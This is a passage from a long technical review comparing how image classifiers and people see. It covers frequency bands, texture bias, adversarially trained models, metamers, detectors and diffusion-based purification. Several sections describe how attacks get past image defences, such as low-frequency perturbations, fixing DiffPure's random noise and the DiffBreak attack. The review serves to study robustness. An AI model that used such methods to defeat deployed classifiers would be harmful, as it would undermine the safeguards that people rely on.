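The other half of the rule did no better, since networks can evidently find signal that people miss at coarse scales too. After severe low-pass filtering, the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but a network still classified more than 30% of them correctly.

### The band of frequencies that people use

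Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need. They added noise at one range of frequencies at a time. If noise in a range makes objects hard to recognise, the person or network must have been using that range.

Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The researchers added noise to the photographs in one of seven frequency ranges, each one octave wide, so the highest frequency in a range was double the lowest. For each range, they found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height. The width was 1.0 octave for people. For the networks, it ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 6.0, for an adversarially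 trained ResNet-50.

The narrow band of frequencies that people use to recognise objects includes fairly fine detail. According to Subramanian and colleagues, it typically centres on 28 to 56 cycles per picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, those waves are four to eight pixels long, so the gibbon's fur in the example above could fall within the band. Noise at frequencies above and below this band impaired the networks but didn't affect people. A rule that copied human vision would therefore have to discount some of the coarsest patterns as well as the finest.

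It is also doubtful that a narrow band makes a viewer robust. Networks with narrower bands tended to classify images by shape more often, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in their shape scores. But adversarial training widened the band, so the networks that best resisted attacks were less like people in this respect. The researchers suggest that narrowing the band might still improve robustness, but acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causation.

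Larger models have narrower bands. *VFA* (2024), a comparison of vision models with people, extrapolates this trend and predicts that a model with about 31 billion parameters would match the human band of one octave. But further training on the standard ImageNet categories widened the band again, so size is not the only influence.

### Attacks at low frequencies

A blur can only remove a perturbation that consists of fine detail, and attackers can use other kinds. Yin and colleagues attacked every picture in a test set and measured the frequencies of the successful perturbations. For a standard CIFAR-10 model, the perturbations were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so they had a larger share of fine detail than natural pictures, in which low frequencies dominate. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like the pictures themselves.

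The researchers also added waves of a single frequency to pictures. The standard model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves with an ℓ2 size of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable. These waves are regular stripes, and making them takes no knowledge of the network's gradients.

Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who searched among low frequencies would easily find errors. JPEG compression, which several teams proposed as a defence because it discards fine detail, therefore should not be expected to stop a determined attacker. Some later defences compare a picture at several resolutions instead of discarding the finest one.

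### Newer measurements of texture bias

The claim that networks go by texture has become less secure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the elephant's "texture" also included colours and pieces of contour, and that it filled the background as well as the cat. They add that people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

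Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture while mostly keeping edges, or cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered pictures. The table gives the share of ordinary accuracy that each retained.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares |
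|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling small squares leaves the texture within them intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on this test, but the basic ResNet-50 did worst on it. Burgert and colleagues infer that it relies on local shape, such as the contour of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence. Smoothing never removes texture completely, so the figures in the second column may understate how much texture matters.

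Two other studies question the original test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the misleading texture from only the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised pictures did, although the networks had not changed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a new test from pictures whose shapes or textures people can clearly recognise. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 in the old test and 0.49 in the new one. The second figure depends on the 20 categories the researchers chose for their distinctive shapes or textures.

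In the new test, people also saw textures without the objects' shapes, from categories such as honeycomb and brain coral, and named them with substantial agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.80, compared with 0.29 for the textures in the old test. This matters for the rule because it shows that people accept a small repeated pattern as a sign of some categories. Texture also helps to classify aerial photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that networks classifying them lost much of their accuracy when texture was smoothed, probably because repeated patterns distinguish fields from housing.

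Large models generally balance shape and texture more as people do. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported the most human-like balance up to that time, and Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. But size does not reliably predict this preference. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between preference for shape and the size of the language component in models that answer questions about pictures, and the largest models did not have the strongest preference.

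*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard image models still relied mainly on texture, while models trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. Like the original test, the study used pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, so some of the objections to that test may apply here too.

### Ordinary photographs that mislead a model

Fine detail can also cause errors when nobody has attacked the picture. *Natural Jammers* compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 unaltered photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The standard model was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 70.4%, but it misclassified 2,140 photographs that the robust model got right. The study calls these photographs "jammed", on the theory that non-robust features lead the standard model to the wrong answer.

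Removing all frequencies above 50 cycles per picture corrected the standard model's answer on 31.8% of the jammed photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had selected photographs that the model got wrong, so any change in its answers could only raise the score. Some of the 2,140 photographs are probably just cases where two imperfect models happen to disagree.

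The researchers then tested whether the fine detail was misleading by itself. They combined the high frequencies of a jammed photograph with the low frequencies of a photograph that both models had classified correctly. If the fine detail alone could mislead the standard model, the model should have repeated its earlier mistake on the new picture, but it did so in only 0.17% of cases. When the researchers recombined the two parts of the same jammed photograph, the mistake returned 99.9% of the time, which confirms that splitting and recombining the photographs did not remove it.

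*Natural Jammers* explains this by "spectral-spatial locking", meaning that fine detail misleads the model only when it lines up with particular structures in the picture. The experiment rules out a pattern that works equally well in any picture. It less clearly shows that precise alignment matters, because the new picture's own low frequencies may have outweighed the transplanted detail.

Cropping gives some further support. Trimming 2% from the edges and resizing each picture removed 738 photographs from the jammed set but added 873 others. Which photographs were jammed also varied greatly between types of network. Deleting "bad" photographs or frequencies would therefore not solve the problem, because whether a detail misleads depends on the rest of the picture and on the model. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how people would interpret these details.

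### What a filter removes

The same filter made the standard model misclassify about 4,900 (14.9%) of the 33,071 photographs that both models had originally classified correctly. It corrected about 680 errors, so it introduced about seven errors for each one it corrected. That ratio excludes any new errors on photographs that only the standard model had originally classified correctly.

Training a network on filtered pictures reduces the accuracy lost to filtering but doesn't eliminate the loss. Yin and colleagues trained networks with a low-pass filter in front of them. Their ImageNet filter removed everything above about 22 cycles per picture in each direction, including all of the gibbon's fur in the example above.

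| Test pictures | No filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undamaged | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, undamaged | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, out of focus | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, fog | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% |

The filtered network did better on blurred pictures, where the fine detail was already damaged. It did much worse on foggy pictures, since fog mainly disturbs the low frequencies the network had to rely on.

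Suppressing fine detail also gives little protection from attacks. Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters in the first layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network, which makes it less responsive to fine detail. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a multi-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%. An adversarially trained network did better on both measures, scoring 70.7% and 40.3%.

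In medicine, fine detail may be what a doctor is looking for. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Breast Microcalcification Diagnosis Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network from Digital Mammograms* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a cluster of them as a primary sign of cancer. Radiologists often have to zoom in to see them, and blurring makes them much harder to see.

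Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, cite an earlier experiment in which experts rated mammograms as normal or abnormal. The experiment measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people separate the two groups better. The experts' d′ was 1.06 for unfiltered mammograms, 0.26 without the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and 0.96 without the low frequencies, which carry coarse shapes. For someone equally likely to misjudge a normal mammogram and an abnormal one, these values correspond to about 70%, 55% and 68% correct. Removing the fine detail therefore eliminated most of the experts' advantage over guessing, while removing the coarse shapes made little difference.

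Raat and Evans then showed mammograms to 34 radiologists for half a second each. Some came from women who had no visible lesion yet but developed cancer within the next three years. Removing the lowest frequencies made the radiologists better at identifying these cases at two of the four cut-offs tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect under the rule, but the benefit did not change steadily with the cut-off, so the result needs repeating.

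The value of fine detail can vary even within one kind of image. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave ten radiologists and a set of networks the same 720 breast examinations, blurred to varying degrees. For microcalcifications, blurring made both groups worse at detecting cancer. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it impaired only the networks.

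Much of the fine detail that only the networks used lay outside the areas the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. This detail could come from the disease or from the equipment, as could the non-robust features that Mouton and colleagues found in other medical images. A filter strong enough to remove the detail would also blur the calcium deposits.

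## Whether adversarially trained models see what people see

A low-pass filter removes fine detail regardless of what it shows. Adversarial training keeps the detail but trains a classifier to give the same answer for every version of a photograph within the perturbation budget. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the perturbations that changed people's answers came from a model trained this way, so robust models seem to share something with human vision that standard models lack. Their boundary between cats and dogs may still differ from people's.

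### What the budget assumes

Adversarial training treats every change within the budget as noise. This assumption comes from human judgement, not from the photographs or labels. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity" between images. They used the ℓ∞ norm as a natural starting point and left better measures of similarity to future research. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set depends on the domain, and mention other researchers who used rotations or smooth distortions.

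*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) calls the budget a prior, a preference that designers build into a model before it sees any data. If the budget consists of changes that people ignore, the model has to ignore them too, which should push it towards features that people use. The paper compares this prior with convolutional layers, which engineers introduced so that networks would cope with shifted pictures.

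This prior provides some of the information that the labels lack. In Armstrong's pictures of one digit above another, it would exclude a rule that depends on faint static, but it would not help to choose between the top and bottom digits, because changing either one requires a perturbation far larger than the budget allows.

The budget also covers very few images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures, allowing each value in a picture to change by up to 8 levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and each can vary over at most 16/255 of the full scale. One picture and all its permitted versions fill at most (16/255)^3072 of the space of possible pictures, or about one part in 10^3694. All 300 million together fill less than one part in 10^3685. Volume is a crude measure, since nearly all of that space is static that nobody would classify.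 But Reznik and colleagues point out that even for recognisable images, the training objective gives no direct guidance outside these small neighbourhoods about where one category ends and another begins.

### Gradients that look like objects

For standard models, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looks like random noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that for robust models, the gradient follows edges and other features that people notice, even with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping for display. Researchers call gradients like this perceptually aligned.

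Tsipras and colleagues also attacked standard and robust models with perturbations much larger than those used in training. The attacks on standard models produced pictures that looked like noisy copies of the original. The attacks on robust models often produced pictures that looked like another category, with plausible pictures in between. The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory".

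Other ways of making a model robust have a similar effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found aligned gradients in models that use randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that they resisted attacks much better. But models can have aligned gradients without being very robust. According to *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), this is true of models trained with small perturbation budgets, which are about as accurate as standard models.

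Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They assume that photographs lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change to a photograph then has two parts. One moves along the surface towards other plausible photographs, and the other moves off it, towards images that no camera would produce. For small random changes, they prove that two quantities are equal:

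- the share of the model's squared response that comes from the part off the surface;
- ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖², the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface.

A model that ignores changes off the surface therefore has a gradient that points along the surface, towards plausible photographs. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, but it is harder to explain why adversarial training makes a model ignore those changes, since the budget limits changes equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs. It can ignore changes off the surface without losing accuracy, so training removes its responses to those first.

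Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues fit this account. As they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to be more robust, the networks' response to changes off the surface fell first, while their response to changes along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the response along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Alignment peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that a model can be too robust, as Tramèr and colleagues had argued from invariance errors.

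The explanation is less closely tied to human perception than the word "perceptually" suggests. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing each gradient with the output of an image-generating model, using a third network to score the similarity. That score tends to match human judgements, but no people took part. They also define signal as anything that predicts the label, which would include a background that often appears with a category. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they follow this signal, but their theorems do not prove it.

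The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* pointed out that claims about robust models being aligned with people rested mostly on visualisations. It called for experiments with human subjects.

### Pictures matched to a model's internal responses

Researchers can also look for differences between pictures that a model doesn't detect. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one photograph until a network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to another, using the same kind of search that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild their training pictures. The result still looked like the first photograph when the network was standard, but resembled the second when it was robust, even for pictures from categories outside the training set. When the search had to stay close to the first photograph, it could not match a robust network's response to the second, even with changes well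 beyond the size used in training. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends beyond the small changes to training pictures that it directly covers.

Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random static and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. They call the result a model metamer. All later stages then respond alike to both pictures, so the network gives them the same label. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

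For standard networks, people recognised metamers made from early stages, which closely resemble the photograph. People's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like static. Training on stylised pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, with every network design and perturbation size the researchers tried. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit did not come simply from training on altered pictures. Favouring smooth pictures in the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network. The same pattern appeared in networks that recognise spoken words.

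Even so, people recognised every network's late-stage metamers less well than ordinary photographs. The forced-choice task also overstates how well people recognised the metamers, because a viewer who sees only a vague animal shape can rule out most of the 16 categories.

Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Across 26 vision models, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well, and people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

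Robustness and metamers test different things. Robustness tests whether a model keeps its answer when an image changes in ways people don't see. The metamer test checks whether people keep their answer when an image changes in ways the model doesn't register. Adversarial training directly rewards only robustness, so it doesn't guarantee the improvement found on the metamer test. Passing the metamer test is not enough to show that a model sees as people do. Feather and colleagues note that a model that merely copied its input would pass, since its only metamer would be the original photograph.

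Many of the ways the networks differed from people were peculiar to a single network. When other networks could not recognise one network's metamer, people usually couldn't either. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, since other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained models more often. Each person may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can yet construct metamers for an individual brain to test this.

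### Pictures on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested the boundaries between categories directly, using pictures called controversial stimuli. They searched for a picture that one robust ImageNet classifier confidently classified as, say, a lion and another confidently classified as a race car, then asked people which it was.

The search did not adjust pixels. It adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. For classifiers f and g and categories A and B, it minimised

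−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

which approaches zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients. Searches that adjust pixels to set robust models against each other had often produced pictures that people could not recognise. The generator's pictures all contained object-like forms, although some were ambiguous.

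The researchers used four robust classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. These make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to give the two classifiers in a pair different categories from the set of eight. With three pictures for each combination, that gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them without a time limit, so each picture was judged ten times. For each picture, they chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

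The table shows how often each source predicted one person's choice, where guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| Four robust models, on pictures made to set them against another model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures made with two of the other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, on all the pictures | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
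| One other person | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the pictures in the first row | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The design largely determines the first row, though it looks like the most striking result. If two models always disagree and a person has to choose between their answers, the person agrees with exactly one of them, so the models' agreement with people must average 50%, however good or bad the models are. The four models scored 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which average 50%.

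No model in that row stood out. If one of the four had matched people 86% of the time, the others would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose preferences followed one of the models, and that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real people, the most uneven split within any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the six splits differed reliably from an even one. No model stood out on the pictures that all ten people classified alike, either.

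Four models that are usually right could still produce an even split if their rare errors fell on different images. The search selects images on which two models disagree, so whenever people classify such an image consistently, at least one of the two models is wrong. The first row therefore shows that a search can find serious errors in each model, but not how common those errors are.

The 17 models that played no part in making the pictures are better evidence, because nothing forced their average to 50%. They agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' agreement above chance was a little over half that of another person. All 17 predicted a person's answers clearly less well than the majority of the other people did. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often.

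These figures do not describe ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected pictures on which robust models disagree, and the 17 models probably share some weaknesses with the four used in the search. The study also included no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improved agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in which adversarial training apparently did improve it. When a robust model and a standard one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

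The pictures are also not small perturbations. BigGAN made them from scratch, and nothing kept them within 4/255 of a photograph, the budget used to train the models. The models' errors on them show that a model can be robust to perturbations within that budget and still disagree with people about pictures that people classify consistently.

### How much of image space counts as "cat"

The search for disputed pictures examined a small, photograph-like region of the space of images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, considered the whole space. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as

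{ x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

This is the set of all images x that the network assigns to category c with more than 90% confidence, where D is the number of values in an image. To sample the set, the researchers started from random noise and followed the network's gradient until its confidence in c passed 90%.

They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

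d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. d equals D if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. Three directions with variances of 10, 10 and 1 give a d of 21²/201, or about 2.2, because the third adds little variance.

| Network | Values per picture | Photographs | Images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
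| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, gave a similar result to the ResNet-50. Its figure was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, also gave much higher figures for networks than for photographs.

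Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, some of those images must lie close to any picture of a dog. The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so in a simplified model, each direction in which the set does not extend adds 1/6 to the average squared distance between the set and a random image. The missing directions add about 510 if the set extends in 10 of 3,072 dimensions, but 2 if it extends in 3,060.

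The researchers tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the more robust networks, the sets had lower dimensions, and a search starting from static had to travel further to reach them. Most samples looked like static to people. The recognisable ones came from the most robust networks, in the categories with the lowest dimensions. One network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, categories whose sets had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. Another network, with 43% accuracy under attack, had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable.

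The correlation between dimension and distance is weaker support than it seems, because both come from the same search. Random static has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If tiny changes to static make a network confident that it is a cat, the samples are still almost random static, so their measured dimension has to be high. If the search had started from photographs of trucks, equally tiny changes would have left pictures that still looked like trucks, with a participation ratio close to that of truck photographs. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects that the network classifies almost any static as a cat after tiny changes. This is a serious difference from people, but it doesn't independently explain why such small changes are enough.

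The 90% threshold also affects networks unequally. Robust networks usually give correctly classified photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so their set may exclude most real photographs of cats. Raising a threshold can only shrink a set, so the 90% threshold may account for part of the drop in dimension.

Photographs may also be the wrong comparison, because they include only what people have photographed, while the network's set includes every image it would assign to the class. People would still call a photograph a cat if invisible noise were added to it, and that noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, then, the set of images that people call "cat" has 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of the set that any of these networks classifies as "cat", robust or not, because a small enough change to an image never lowers the confidence from 95% to below 90%.

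The participation ratio largely avoids this objection because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose the pixel values in cat photographs typically vary by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10. Adding random noise of up to 8 levels raises the ratio to about 10.1, and adding noise as strong as the variation in the photographs raises it only to about 40.

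But people accept more than noisy photographs. Suppose a cat fills one quarter of a picture and random static fills the rest. On the same assumptions, a collection of such pictures has a participation ratio of about 230. People might struggle to recognise a cat only 16 pixels wide, but if they could, the set of images they accept would be about as varied as the set for the most robust networks, which has a measured ratio of 250. Such pictures can't explain the gap between people and standard networks, which is far too large. To measure the gap between people and the most robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues would need to sample the images that people accept, not just the photographs they take.

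## Using image models, detectors and human judgement to tell them apart

Blurring and adversarial training both apply a fixed rule about which changes to ignore. Other proposals add a source of information. A detector checks for signs that someone altered the picture, and a model of natural images estimates which pictures a camera might produce. Records of human judgement show what people see, which neither a detector nor an image model can do.

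### Detecting that someone altered the picture

Suppose a detector looks for one faint pattern, and every attacked picture contains it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a picture with the pattern is the product of an attack:

odds of attack = (attacked pictures ÷ natural pictures) × P(pattern | attacked) ÷ P(pattern | natural)

Suppose attackers have altered 1 picture in 10,000, and a detector flags the pattern they added. A million pictures then include 100 attacked ones. If the pattern also occurs in 1 natural picture in a million, the detector flags about one natural picture too, so the odds that a flagged picture was attacked are about 100 to 1. But an attacker can choose a pattern found in 1 natural picture in 100. The detector then flags about 10,000 natural pictures, the odds fall to about 1 to 100, and about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

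Attacks that use common patterns are therefore harder to detect, and the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks do use patterns from natural photographs. A detector could still look for unusual combinations. A pattern found in 1% of all photographs might occur in only one panda photograph in a million, which would bring the odds back to 100 to 1 for a picture of a panda. But to use that figure, the detector has to identify the picture as a panda, despite a perturbation designed to hide this.

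Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject a picture. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the original label. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at distance ε/2:

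1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture by at most ε/2. The original is within the range of the search and the detector accepts it, so the search finds at least one accepted picture. Any other picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

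The search would take far too long to run, so the theorem is more useful for checking claims about detectors than for building a practical classifier. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly achieved 75% accuracy against perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best one known at the time had 30% accuracy at that size. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Many detectors have failed against attackers who knew of them and designed perturbations to evade them.

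Under Tramèr's argument, a good detector would be less surprising if unlimited computation made robust classification much easier. Tramèr knows of no way to use computation to do this, and the results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

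The theorem holds for any measure of distance, including one that matched human judgement. But like adversarial training, it assumes the original label is correct for every picture within ε. One MNIST detector in the survey supposedly withstood changes with an ℓ2 size of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another category. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 5. The detector could not reject the 5 without also rejecting ordinary digits, and "5" would be the correct answer.

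### Errors near the true boundary

A defender could ignore a picture's history and ask whether it is the sort of picture that occurs naturally. This is hard to test with photographs because nobody knows exactly which ones could occur. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses drawings instead. Each shows a single curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers and computes the right answer, so the researchers could change the numbers slightly and check whether the right answer changed.

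Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet. The model made few mistakes on new drawings, and most were near the true boundary. For 53% of the mistakes, a very small change to the numbers used to generate the drawing changed the right answer, compared with only 6% of drawings in general. A typical mistake involved a crossing that was hard for a person to spot, and they call such errors excusable.

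| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Changes to the generating numbers | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Changes to the pixels, ℓ2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random noise added to the pixels | Changes to the pixels, ℓ2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

Attacks on the numbers that generate a drawing always produce another valid drawing, and they did little damage. Attacks on the pixels can produce images outside the set of valid drawings, and they fooled the network on easy drawings as well as hard ones, although the changes were very hard to see. Training with random noise, which in effect adds noisy drawings to the valid set, prevented about 92% of the errors caused by pixel attacks. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary.

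This is good evidence that most inexcusable errors can come from pictures outside the natural set. But the noise was about 32 times the size of the attack, and covering that much space gets harder as pictures get larger. When the researchers doubled the drawings' width and height and the size of the attack, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, even with noise training.

The drawings also differ from photographs in a way that favours the method. Whether a curve crosses itself depends only on its shape, and the researchers could be confident that no accidental pattern in the drawings predicted the answer. Any pixel pattern unrelated to the curve was therefore noise by design. Photographs do contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a perturbation can imitate them. Kindermans and Staats say their results don't contradict those of Ilyas and colleagues, and suggest deliberately adding such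 patterns to the drawings.

### Cleaning the picture first

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from pictures, so it has to learn what natural pictures look like. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposed using one to clean a picture before classifying it. The method, DiffPure, adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to reconstruct a natural-looking picture. According to *ADBM* (2024), adding more noise improves accuracy under attack but steadily reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

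DiffPure at first seemed about as good as adversarial training. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) pointed out that researchers often tested such methods with attacks tailored to adversarially trained models. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) lists estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which fell as the tests improved.

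| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original test | 70.64% |
| Attack using full gradients, averaged over the random noise | 46.84% |
| Re-evaluation in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Attack and test using the same random noise | 16.8% |

The last figure is so low because DiffPure draws new random noise every time it runs. An attacker computes a perturbation for one draw, but DiffPure then uses another. Yuezhang and Wei removed this obstacle by using the same noise for the attack and the test. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet with a similar method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concludes that these methods mainly evade attacks rather than remove the perturbation.

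A real attacker usually can't predict the noise, so 16.8% and 23.7% may understate the protection in practice. They are still better for judging whether the method separates noise from signal, because we learn nothing about the perturbation when an attack fails through bad luck.

On CIFAR-10, cleaning also moved the attacked pictures further from the originals, from an average ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 to 3.6. Yuezhang and Wei found that the protection comes instead from compressing the differences between pictures. With the noise fixed, pictures that started within about 1.0 of their common centre ended up within about 0.24 of it, so the classifier received nearly the same picture whichever one the attacker had chosen. Methods that compressed the differences more were more robust.

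By their analysis, the compression mainly shrinks changes that lead away from natural pictures and largely preserves those that lead towards other natural pictures. This would suit a defender if attackers used only unnatural patterns, but an attack called DiffBreak uses smooth, broad changes that stay closer to the statistics of natural images. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, to 0.0%. The purifier *TARO* proposes withstood the attack much better. DiffBreak does not obey the usual pixel limits, so the 0.0% figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

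### Modelling each category

A generative classifier uses a model of natural images to choose the label. For each category y, it estimates how probable the picture x would be among pictures of that category, then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

An ordinary classifier learns p("tank" | x) directly, so in the tank story it could rely on sunshine alone. A model of p(x | "tank") has to account for the tank as well as the sky, so it may depend less on any one cue.

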